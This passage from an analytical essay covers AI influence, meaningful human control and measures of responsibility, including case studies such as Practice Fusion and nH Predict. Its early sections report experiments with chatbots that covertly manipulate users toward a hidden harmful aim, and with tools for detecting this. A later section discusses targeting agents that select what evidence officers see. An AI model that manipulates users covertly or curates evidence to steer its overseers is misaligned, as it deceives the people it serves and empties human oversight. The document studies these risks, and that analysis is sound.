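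These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a real shop or clinic. The products had no brand names, and the participants were not spending their own money and could ask only the assistant. It is also unclear how professionals would do on questions they know well.

Telling people about the manipulation while it happens seems to help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of an interface that does this. Each of the 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then tagged each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the tactic and the motive behind it. On a 100-point scale, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and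 3.3 points with it.

But the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, so it didn't have to detect anything. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to accurate warnings, but nobody can yet reliably provide such warnings about a supplier's secret instructions. It also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have become just as suspicious of good advice after a false warning.

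Participants who saw the warnings trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, but their willingness to act on its advice fell less. They also ended up as confident in their beliefs as those who saw no warnings. A doctor could likewise know that a tool has a sponsor and still follow it more than she should.

A label that only identifies a text as AI-written appears to be much weaker. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Their support for the policies shifted by almost 10 points on average. The shift did not differ meaningfully between texts labelled as written by an AI and those labelled as written by a human expert, although over 90% believed the label. Those messages had no hidden aim, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, disclosing the sponsor and its motive is probably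 more useful than disclosing that a machine was involved.

### Why eight weeks of covert persuasion did so little

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best evidence against alarm about covert AI persuasion. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, which shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

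AI can persuade people who are willing to listen. In experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), it was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the participants had signed up for the conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into a conversation, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no sign of such strong effects outside studies.

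Doctors had less opportunity to avoid Practice Fusion's alert. It appeared whenever a patient met the criteria. By the end of November 2016, it had appeared in 21 million visits to 97,000 healthcare providers, or about 216 visits each in under five months. It also appeared just as the doctor was about to choose a treatment, with the sponsor's product one click away. A doctor who consults an AI assistant, by contrast, has raised the subject herself and wants an answer.

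Prior opinions probably also affect how easily people are swayed. People may have held a view on economic policy for years, whereas Sabour and colleagues' participants had never seen the products before. A doctor may be harder to sway about a disease she treats every week than about one she last encountered as a student.

Even a tiny effect can be worth paying for. Practice Fusion's forecast of 2,777 extra patients amounts to about one for every 2,700 patients who triggered the alert in those first months. No experiment with 3,160 people could have detected a change that small, yet the forecast was worth millions of dollars to the drug company. So the experiment by Velez and colleagues is reassuring about voters, but much less reassuring about software that doctors use with millions of patients.

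### Steering what people learn

A drug company that paid for a set of teaching cases could make its own drug the right answer unusually often, while keeping every case medically sound. No experiment has tested this on professionals.

Practice Fusion's plans came close to it. Its proposal to the drug company included "educational messages" for doctors whose patients had chronic pain, and one stated goal was to teach doctors which patients were suitable for extended-release opioids. A doctor who saw the alert hundreds of times may also have come to regard these drugs as a routine option, and continued to do so after the alert disappeared. Checking this would require comparing her prescriptions before, during and after the alert, but the statement of facts has no figures for the period after it ended.

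New doctors may be more vulnerable because they have fewer habits of their own. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), an Italian newspaper column, raises the concern that trainees who receive ready-made summaries before learning to write their own will not notice when the summaries are wrong. If advertisers influenced the summaries, trainees would be even less likely to notice errors.

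### When being deceived is an excuse

Porter and colleagues' account of moral responsibility implies that people are to blame only for what they could have foreseen, so deception can excuse a decision-maker. If somebody hides a fact from a doctor, however, that excuses her only if she could not have discovered it by doing her job properly.

A hypothetical doctor sees Practice Fusion's alert in 2017 and picks an extended-release opioid from its menu for a patient with moderate pain who has never taken opioids. She doesn't know that a drug company paid for the alert, but her choice is wrong regardless. She could have known that from the CDC's public guidelines and the drug's official label, which reserved it for severe, long-term pain that other treatments could not control. The deception makes her less blameworthy, since the companies set out to encourage this mistake, but she is still partly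 to blame.

The other doctor's patient had severe, constant pain and met the conditions on the drug's label. Several treatments were reasonable, and the alert led her to choose the sponsor's drug. She made no medical error, and nothing in the patient's record would have revealed the payment. The deception excuses her completely, even if another treatment would have worked better for her patient.

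It would be unfair to expect her to have investigated the software. Researchers from the two companies announced in 2017 that they were studying such a tool, according to the Los Angeles Times, but a doctor who saw the announcement would have learned only of a research project, not of a sales target. One Atlanta dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years learned of the deal from the news. A large clinic was in a better position because it was choosing free software from a company that relied on advertising revenue, and it could have asked in writing who paid for the alerts.

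Failing to check becomes a fault when someone has reason to be suspicious, has a check that would probably work, and is responsible for checking. Since the settlement in 2020, anyone who buys sponsored clinical software has had reason to be suspicious, so failing to check is harder to excuse now than it was in 2016.

Most of the doctors whom NBC interviewed about OpenEvidence said that they opened the sources only when an answer surprised them. This is a sensible way to catch random mistakes when time is short, but it works badly against a sponsor, whose best strategy is to favour one of several answers that no doctor would find surprising. It seems harsh to blame a busy doctor for missing such a bias, since she could not detect it by reading the sources anyway, but a hospital would be at fault if it relied on her to do so.

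People whose job is oversight can also be deceived. In December 2016, one of the drug company's lawyers attended a presentation at which Practice Fusion reported a general shift towards extended-release opioids. She had reservations and considered pausing the alert. The materials Practice Fusion then supplied for the legal review did not explain the commercial purpose. A lawyer who had seen only those materials could fairly say they had misled her, but anyone who had also heard the presentation had good reason to ask for more.

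Whether someone was misled deliberately or by mistake makes little difference to their own blame. If the data supplier in the invented case had mislabelled the scans deliberately, the radiologist would have known exactly as much, so her excuse would be no stronger. The supplier would be far more blameworthy. The hospital's share of the blame might also change, because an audit designed to find honest mistakes can miss deliberately hidden errors.

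The excuse is also hard to use because the deceiver usually holds the evidence. Practice Fusion did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors formally requested documents about the drug company, according to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. If a patient had complained about one of these prescriptions in 2017, a tribunal would have seen the doctor's signature and an ordinary-looking alert. The doctor could not have pleaded deception, because the deal did not become public until January 2020.

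## What human control requires when the human has been influenced

The doctors who saw Practice Fusion's alert could ignore its menu, and the radiologist in the invented case could have overruled the reading assistant. They all had control if control only means being able to make the final decision. Philosophers and engineers have proposed stricter standards, many of them with autonomous weapons in mind. These standards mostly concern what a person can see, understand and stop, and deal less with how she learned to judge what she sees, which is what influence through training changes.

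### More than the last word

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. From 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, circulated papers that called for such control over individual attacks. Many states liked the idea, partly because it spared them from defining "autonomy". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that its supporters thought a person must understand what she is doing to be in control, so pressing a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her is not enough.

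Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Their example is software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did this well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

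The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, nobody meets this condition because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

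In the case of the missed cancer, tracking seems to fail for the same reason as with the huskies. The platform and the assistant both responded to whether a labeller had thought a scan looked normal, rather than to whether the patient had cancer. But the hospital's decision did respond to the reasons that motivated the radiologist, since she would have ordered another scan if she had found the shadow suspicious. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes one reply, which is that a system must track the reasons that really count for or against an action, and not just those that motivate the person. The two usually coincide for a well-taught radiologist, but influence through training can separate them, and then a system can do everything its user wants without being under meaningful human control.

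The tracing condition is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. A developer who knew about the unchecked labels and accepted responsibility for them would satisfy it, even if the radiologist were still as misled. The patient would have someone to hold to account, and the developer would have a motive to fix the labels. But the patient would still not have had the independent second opinion he probably thought he was getting.

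Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make this possible. A pilot can check an aircraft's collision-avoidance system or rely on an inspector who has, but a trainee would already have to know radiology to check whether a platform teaches it correctly. The duty to check therefore has to fall on her teacher and the hospital.

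### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions:

- She can change what the system does or what results from it (causal power).
- She knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it (epistemic access).
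- She can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent (self-control).
- She wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

The radiologist had the power to order a scan, was in control of herself and wanted to find cancers. She lacked only the knowledge, and had no sign that she lacked it. A hospital that used the four conditions as a checklist would probably have passed her on all of them, because it would have judged her knowledge by her qualifications. Sterz and colleagues reasonably list expertise in the field as something that helps people notice a system's mistakes, but it helps much less if people learned it from the same labels that produced the mistakes.

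Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. So if the radiologist didn't know enough to oversee the assistant, she wasn't morally responsible for failing to. A hospital cannot consistently say that her check was bound to fail in such cases and also blame her when it fails. The exception is if her ignorance was her own fault, as a drunk driver is to blame for being unfit to drive.

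People's sense of responsibility may not reveal the problem. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. The radiologist had a choice and felt she knew her job, so she might well feel fully responsible.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly difficult tasks: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with it than either the person or the system would alone. The radiologist could probably manage the first, since she could read the X-rays herself if the assistant crashed. She would be much worse at detecting errors she shared with it.

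Besides the person who corrects individual outputs, Gaube and colleagues' framework includes people who look for patterns across many cases and others who enforce rules and contracts. Someone who compared signed-off X-rays with later diagnoses could discover the missed tumours without being able to read an X-ray. In their example of head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. That should work well as long as the hospital has senior radiologists who learned from other material.

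All these accounts assume that the purpose of control is clear. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, identifies five purposes and argues that they need different arrangements. The last column of the table applies these purposes to a reviewer who learned from the AI she reviews.

| Purpose | What control has to provide | If the reviewer shares the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
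| Safety | Fewer harmful mistakes, by whatever arrangement works best | It fails for the shared errors |
| Responsibility | A clearly assigned person who knows enough to form justified beliefs | There is still a person to name, but blaming her may be unfair |
| Dignity | A human being who makes the final decision about someone's life | It may survive, unless dignity requires independent judgment |
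| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand the process and can challenge it | It depends mostly on what those people know |
| Trust in the institution | Sometimes only the appearance of control | It lasts until the public finds out |

A hospital may keep a radiologist in the loop for several of these purposes. If it cannot say which ones, it may treat her signature as proof of safety when the signature only identifies whom to contact about the decision.

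### Does it matter how she came to judge as she does?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's history affects her responsibility. Harry Frankfurt thought it did not. On his view, a person is responsible for what she does if she acts on desires she identifies with (roughly, desires she wants to be moved by), even if somebody else implanted them.

In Alfred Mele's best-known counterexample, Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work, and Beth is an equally talented colleague with other interests. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up as devoted as Ann and is happy about it. Both now pass Frankfurt's test equally well, but only Ann's devotion seems to be her own. Mele argues that this is because Beth's new values bypassed her ability to consider and reject them.

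John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, also think history matters. They require that the process behind a person's decision respond to reasons and be her own. It becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it, by coming to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. This is meant to exclude brainwashing, indoctrination and strong nudging.

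The main difficulty for Mele's side is that everyone's judgment depends on influences they didn't choose. Children don't choose their upbringing, and medical students take most of what they learn on trust. If an unchosen history were an excuse, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Mele's side can answer that an ordinary education leaves people able to question what they were taught. Frankfurt's view has the opposite problem of excusing too few people. The more thoroughly someone conditions a person, the more wholeheartedly she will endorse the result, so on his view the most skilful manipulator would produce the most responsible people.

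The radiologist is somewhere between Beth and an ordinary student. Nobody brainwashed her, and she presumably had textbooks and colleagues as well as the platform. But the platform deducted a point for each faint shadow she flagged and never showed her what happened to the patient, so she had little chance to question that lesson. Mele's reasoning suggests that this part of her judgment was less her own than the rest. For Frankfurt, the decision would be entirely hers because she stood by her idea of a normal scan.

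The dispute is about values, and there was nothing wrong with hers, so it matters less in her case than it seems to. The platform gave her a false belief about what tumours look like, and both sides can excuse someone for a false belief that she had no way to discover. They disagree when training instils priorities, such as how many healthy people are worth scanning to find one tumour, or how much risk to civilians is acceptable in an attack. A trainee could pick up such a priority from the way a platform awards points, and no later diagnosis would prove it wrong.

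Mele and Fischer and Ravizza are more convincing about blame, since it seems unfair to treat Beth exactly like Ann. But accountability involves more than blame. The person who now holds a standard is the one who can explain and change it, wherever she got it, so a tribunal can reasonably question the radiologist and send her for retraining without condemning her. If someone showed her where her standard came from and she kept using it, both sides could hold her responsible from then on.

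### nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, raises the question of how software and management targets might shape such priorities. The software, nH Predict, estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide.

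Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023. In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that they paid for a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a patient. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after it denied coverage. The company denies liability and nearly all the plaintiffs' other allegations.

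The court has dismissed most of the claims, but the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025) confirms that those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith remain. These depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgment, Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December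 2027. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced clinicians' judgment.

If STAT's report is right, the employees had very little room to disagree. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, an employee who allowed one of them an extra week would have had to take about a week from the others. She could still have done so, which would make it an unattractive option but not what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", one that makes no difference. The goal would damage her intentions more than her ability to act. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, in which the person who is supposed to prevent unfair outcomes also has another goal to meet.

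With such a target, the length of a patient's stay would follow the algorithm's estimate more closely than the patient's recovery. Whether this is a failure of tracking depends on whose reasons count. If managers wanted stays to match the estimates, the arrangement would have tracked their reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. That is sensible here because it would make the managers more responsible than the employees who carried out the policy.

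A target like this would also grade employees on how closely they agreed with the algorithm, so nH Predict would train them as well as advise them. Someone who had seen hundreds of similar patients go home on day 17 might come to believe that such patients needed 17 days. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens to insurance staff. If it does, removing the target would not restore their independent judgment, and clinicians could truthfully testify that they had made each decision themselves.

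### AI agents in military targeting

Armed forces could face a similar problem before anyone approves a strike. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models that would combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture of the battlefield. Such an agent plans its own steps, uses other software and equipment, checks the results and tries again until it reaches its goal.

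Suppose a commander tells an AI agent there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent chooses which sensors to redirect, how much confidence is enough and when to consult a human. Davidovic calls this "initiative". The agent also has to interpret conflicting evidence. If a drone shows four vehicles and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number, the agent may ignore the discrepancy or treat it as a clue. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as things change. Because it remembers earlier operations, it may treat two situations differently even when they look the same to the officer in charge.

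Davidovic argues that human judgment must at least be part of the explanation for why one target was hit and not another. She compares the officer who approves the strike to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that a witness saw someone like the suspect nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the police's choice of evidence explains the mistake. Davidovic concludes that if an AI agent chose the evidence the officer saw, the officer's approval does not amount to human judgment in any substantive sense.

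One objection she considers is that people exercised judgment earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. She replies that this judgment is too remote if the agent revises its plans during the mission. Another is that people could supervise the agent in real time. She thinks they could keep up only with the help of more AI, whose interpretations they would then have to trust.

Her argument is strongest for fast operations. Commanders have always relied on analysts who leave things out, and a prosecutor with enough time can ask for the whole file. If an agent showed which evidence it had discarded, an officer planning a strike over several days could still exercise some real judgment. An officer with only minutes could exercise much less, and speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want these agents.

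It is also unclear how widely they are used. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, is built around a language-model agent, but the US defence department called for developing agents for this kind of work in its January 2026 strategy. She also cites a March 2026 New York Times report that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault in a strike on a school in Iran. NBC News, which she cites too, reported that Democrats had asked the Pentagon about the role of AI. Their questions do not show that AI selected the target, so the strike is not evidence for her argument.

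Influence through training would make the officer's position worse. The West Point cadets could look at the aircraft before accepting or rejecting the advice. An officer who sees only a merged picture has to rely on her sense of what is plausible, such as whether the enemy would really hide in that valley. If she acquired that sense from AI-generated exercises that reflected the same tendencies as the agent, a wrong picture could look as she expected. Seeing the discarded evidence would then help her less, since she might discard it too. This is speculation, because no experiment has combined the two kinds of influence.

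Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She wants armed forces to stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, to test agents together with the people who will use them, and to write some rules in fixed code that no language model interprets. She also wants limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome.

### "Humanwashing"

Some critics think talk of human oversight often does more harm than good. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". It makes sense in robotics, where sensors send data to a controller, the controller moves the machine, and the sensors measure the result. Most decision systems get no such feedback. A hiring program, for instance, normally receives no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done. Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase to greenwashing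 because it makes a product sound safe without specifying what the person can see, when she can step in or whether stepping in makes any difference.

They are right about the phrase. "A doctor reviews every result" would have accurately described the hospital in the invented case, and it would have reassured patients for no good reason. Davidovic's fifth purpose, trust in the institution, seems particularly open to this abuse. She allows that the appearance of control may sometimes be the best an institution can do, though she leaves open whether that is a good reason to have it. If the institution knows that the check doesn't work, it is hard to see how keeping up that appearance differs from deceiving the public.

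Oversight may still be useful even when the phrase is misused. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught automated systems' errors, and they warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. Wilson and colleagues don't propose giving it up either, and want researchers to observe how people work with these systems, including how often they override them. An influenced reviewer's override rate would need careful interpretation, since a low rate could mean that the system is good or that she has learned to agree with it.

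Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a different criticism in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: overseeing AI wears down the abilities it requires. People who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention, and people who delegate a task gradually lose the skill to judge it. Someone who met all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions when she was appointed might therefore fail them two years later. The colonoscopy studies don't settle how much skill doctors lose or for how long, but a hospital that tests its reviewers only once would not detect a decline.

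### The person decided about

All these accounts focus on the professional. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that this is the wrong focus, and that it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help to reshape it. Davidovic's fourth purpose supports a similar view. Her example is a prisoner who should be able to challenge his risk score when he applies for parole.

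The argument for this is practical as well as moral. The person the decision is about usually hasn't learned the job from the system, so he may have independent evidence. For example, a patient whose insurer wants to send him home on day 17 knows whether he can climb his own stairs, but a reviewer who learned from the algorithm what a normal recovery looks like might not think to ask him.

Most people can't judge a scan or a statistical model, but they can still challenge a decision if they can supply facts and demand an answer from someone who has not already adopted the system's view. A more serious problem is that challenging a decision takes time, confidence and often money. *The Illusion of Opting* points out that disadvantaged people have fewer trusted guides and less experience dealing with institutions. A right to object could therefore mainly protect people who already know how to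 complain.

People have no chance to object to a decision to target them, so any protection has to come from others. The man with the missed tumour was not much better placed. Someone whose insurer refuses to pay can dispute the refusal, but this patient received good news. He had no reason to question it until he became ill, and a right to challenge the decision would have been little use unless the hospital had also told him how it was made.

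## Measuring how much of a decision was the AI's

Nobody at the hospital could have told the man with the missed tumour how much of the decision was the assistant's. The assistant gave a low score and the radiologist signed, but neither fact shows whether she would have passed the X-ray without the assistant. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure a person's part in such a decision. These measure different things, so a person's part can be high by one measure and low by another.

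### What the system's output leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, look at how well someone could predict a person's final decisions from the system's output alone. The person has contributed nothing if the output determines every decision, and the decisions are entirely hers if the output doesn't help predict them.

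They measure this with entropy, which is how unsure someone is about a result before learning it. The entropy of a yes-or-no decision is zero if the answer is always the same, and reaches its maximum of one bit if yes and no are equally likely. Let *Z* be the decision and *Y* everything the system contributed, such as its data, its analysis and its recommendation. The human share is then

*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

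where *H*(*Z*) is the total uncertainty about the decision and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows *Y*.

Suppose an AI recommends "yes" in half of all cases, and a reviewer follows it 90% of the time, equally often for yes and no. Half her decisions are "yes", so the total uncertainty is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation still faces odds of 90 to 10, which have an entropy of

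−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits.

Her share is therefore 0.47. If she followed the AI 99% of the time, it would be 0.08.

The formula is flawed because it uses only how often each recommendation goes with each decision. A reviewer who never saw the recommendations but reached the same answer in 90% of cases would also score 0.47, although the AI had changed none of her decisions. A reviewer who tossed a coin would score 1, and one who did the opposite of whatever the AI recommended would score 0. Douer and Meyer call the quantity the human's unique contribution, which is fair if "unique" means that it couldn't be predicted from the system. But it measures neither influence nor good judgment. Someone who overrules only the AI's worst mistakes can get the same score as someone who overrules as many recommendations at random.

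Douer and Meyer also calculated what share a perfectly rational person would have, using the example of a weapon system whose operator decides whether to attack. The result depends mainly on whether the operator or the system is better at telling targets from other objects. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero. Her share is the same whether she must approve each attack or can only stop it, provided she has the same information and enough time. It rises if she and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are, because then even an accurate system recommends things she doesn't want.

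These predictions assume that the operator and the system have separate evidence, as when she sees an object's shape and the system detects its radio signals. Influence through training can make this assumption false. The radiologist and the assistant had learned to read faint shadows from the same labels, so a hospital that calculated her share from their separate accuracy rates would have overestimated what she added.

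### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, and the researchers made the overlap large for half the students and small for the rest. A red or green light showed a classification system's output. Each student worked with both a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and an accurate one, which was right 87%.

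| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model was badly wrong in only one case, the one that matters most as AI improves. Weak students with an accurate system contributed almost four times as much as they should have, apparently because they overestimated themselves. They would have classified more items correctly by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. So a large human share can be a sign of algorithm aversion, and a hospital that set its staff a target for human share might get worse decisions.

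In a second experiment, 30 weak students used two accurate systems. One was balanced, and the other was so cautious that it flagged almost every defective item and 65% of the good ones. The students' measured share was 43% with the balanced system (the model again predicted 12%) and 85% with the cautious one (predicted 73%). People evidently make more of the decision themselves when a system's priorities differ from their own, even if the system is better than they are at telling good items from defective ones.

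The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Weak students gave themselves 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Across the groups, the ratings closely followed the measured shares, but they depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what the students had done. The questions were about relying on the system rather than accepting blame. On a separate item about whether a person using the system "remains responsible", weak students with the accurate system averaged 4.3. They seem to have thought that someone could contribute little and still be responsible, though answers to different questions are hard to compare.

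### A single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* to ask when ignoring a warning is a person's fault. For a long series of decisions, they apply the same entropy formula to the records. The formula needs frequencies, which a single decision doesn't provide, so they propose two other measures for single decisions.

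One measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. In one example, a system raises an alarm, and the alarm alone implies a 72% probability of a real problem. The person's own observation alone implies 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. On a standard scale of distance between probabilities, this combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's. The person's share is the distance from the system's estimate divided by the sum of both distances, which is 79% when calculated from the unrounded values. The person supplied most of the information for this decision, although the system was generally better at the task.

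The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. Douer and Meyer give 10 points for a right decision, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for a missed problem. With an 8% chance of a problem, dismissing the alarm is worth 7.6 points on average and accepting it −8.4. They calculate the score by raising the mathematical constant *e* to the value of the chosen action and dividing the result by *e* raised to the value of the best action. Dismissing the alarm scores 1 and accepting it scores almost 0, so a person who dismissed it acted reasonably even if the problem turned out to be real.

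That verdict is sensible, but the score depends on the units. Dividing all the points by 100 would change nothing about the choice, yet it would raise the score for accepting the alarm from almost 0 to 85% reasonable. A court should be very wary of such a number unless somebody has justified the scale.

Neither measure would detect what went wrong in the radiologist's case. If her own impression and the assistant's score pointed equally strongly to a normal scan, her share of the information would be 50%, as if two independent sources had agreed. Signing the report would also count as reasonable, given what she believed. Both measures treat her reading of the shadow as her own evidence, regardless of how she learned to read it.

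### Counting what would have had to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from causes instead of predictability. They set a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome at

1 / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on her. Someone who was not a cause at all gets 0.

Suppose three doctors vote on whether to call a patient back, and the majority decides. If the vote is 2–1 against, either doctor in the majority could have changed the result alone, so *N* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The doctor who wanted to call the patient back has a degree of 0. If all three vote against, no doctor's vote would have mattered unless one colleague had switched first, so *N* is 1 and each has a degree of ½. The degrees add up to 2 in the first vote and 1.5 in the second,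 so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also includes the caution that they don't behave like probabilities.

In the case of the missed cancer, assume again that the bad teaching and the low score were each enough to cause the miss, and that better labels would have corrected both. The teaching and the score then have a degree of ½ each. The labels have a degree of 1, and so does the radiologist's signature, because a different decision by her would have led to another scan. The measure doesn't single her out. But someone has to decide what goes into the causal model, and an investigator who didn't know about the labels would leave them out and assign them no responsibility.

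Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that the law may care more about what someone should have known than about what they did know. The radiologist would have expected almost no chance of harm from passing the scan, so her blame would be close to zero. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and they don't offer their definitions as a full account of moral responsibility. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate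 responsibility.

### Responsibility that falls on several people or on nobody

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. If more than one person passes this test, responsibility is diffuse, and each can blame the others. If nobody passes, there is a responsibility gap.

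Their example of a gap is a prisoner on death row who needs the support of both a clemency board and the governor. If both refuse, neither could have saved him alone. Diffusion arises, for example, when two factories pollute a river and kill fish that would have survived if either factory had refrained.

A hospital's rules for double reading can create both problems. If the hospital recalls a patient only when both readers request it, and both miss a tumour, neither reader could have secured the recall alone. If one request is enough, both are responsible, because either could have secured it. A radiologist who sees only the scans that software has flagged cannot catch anything the software misses on the rest. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

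Making people decide in turn sometimes helps, because whoever goes last knows what the others have done and may be able to prevent the outcome alone. It doesn't help the prisoner, whichever of the two decides first. Jiang and Naumov prove that no efficient general method can check a set of rules for gaps or diffusion, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order. This hardly matters for two readers and a computer, because all the combinations can be listed on one page. A bigger weakness is that the test only checks whether a preventive action was available. The radiologist passes the test because she could have ordered another scan, even though she didn't know she needed to.

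Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, account for attempts that might fail. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed 20% of the time for the first car and 60% for the second, so even if both had tried, they would have crashed 12% of the time. That leaves 88 percentage points of avoidable risk to divide between them. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each participant makes across every order in which the participants could be added. The first car gets 64 points and the second 24, because the first was better able to stop.

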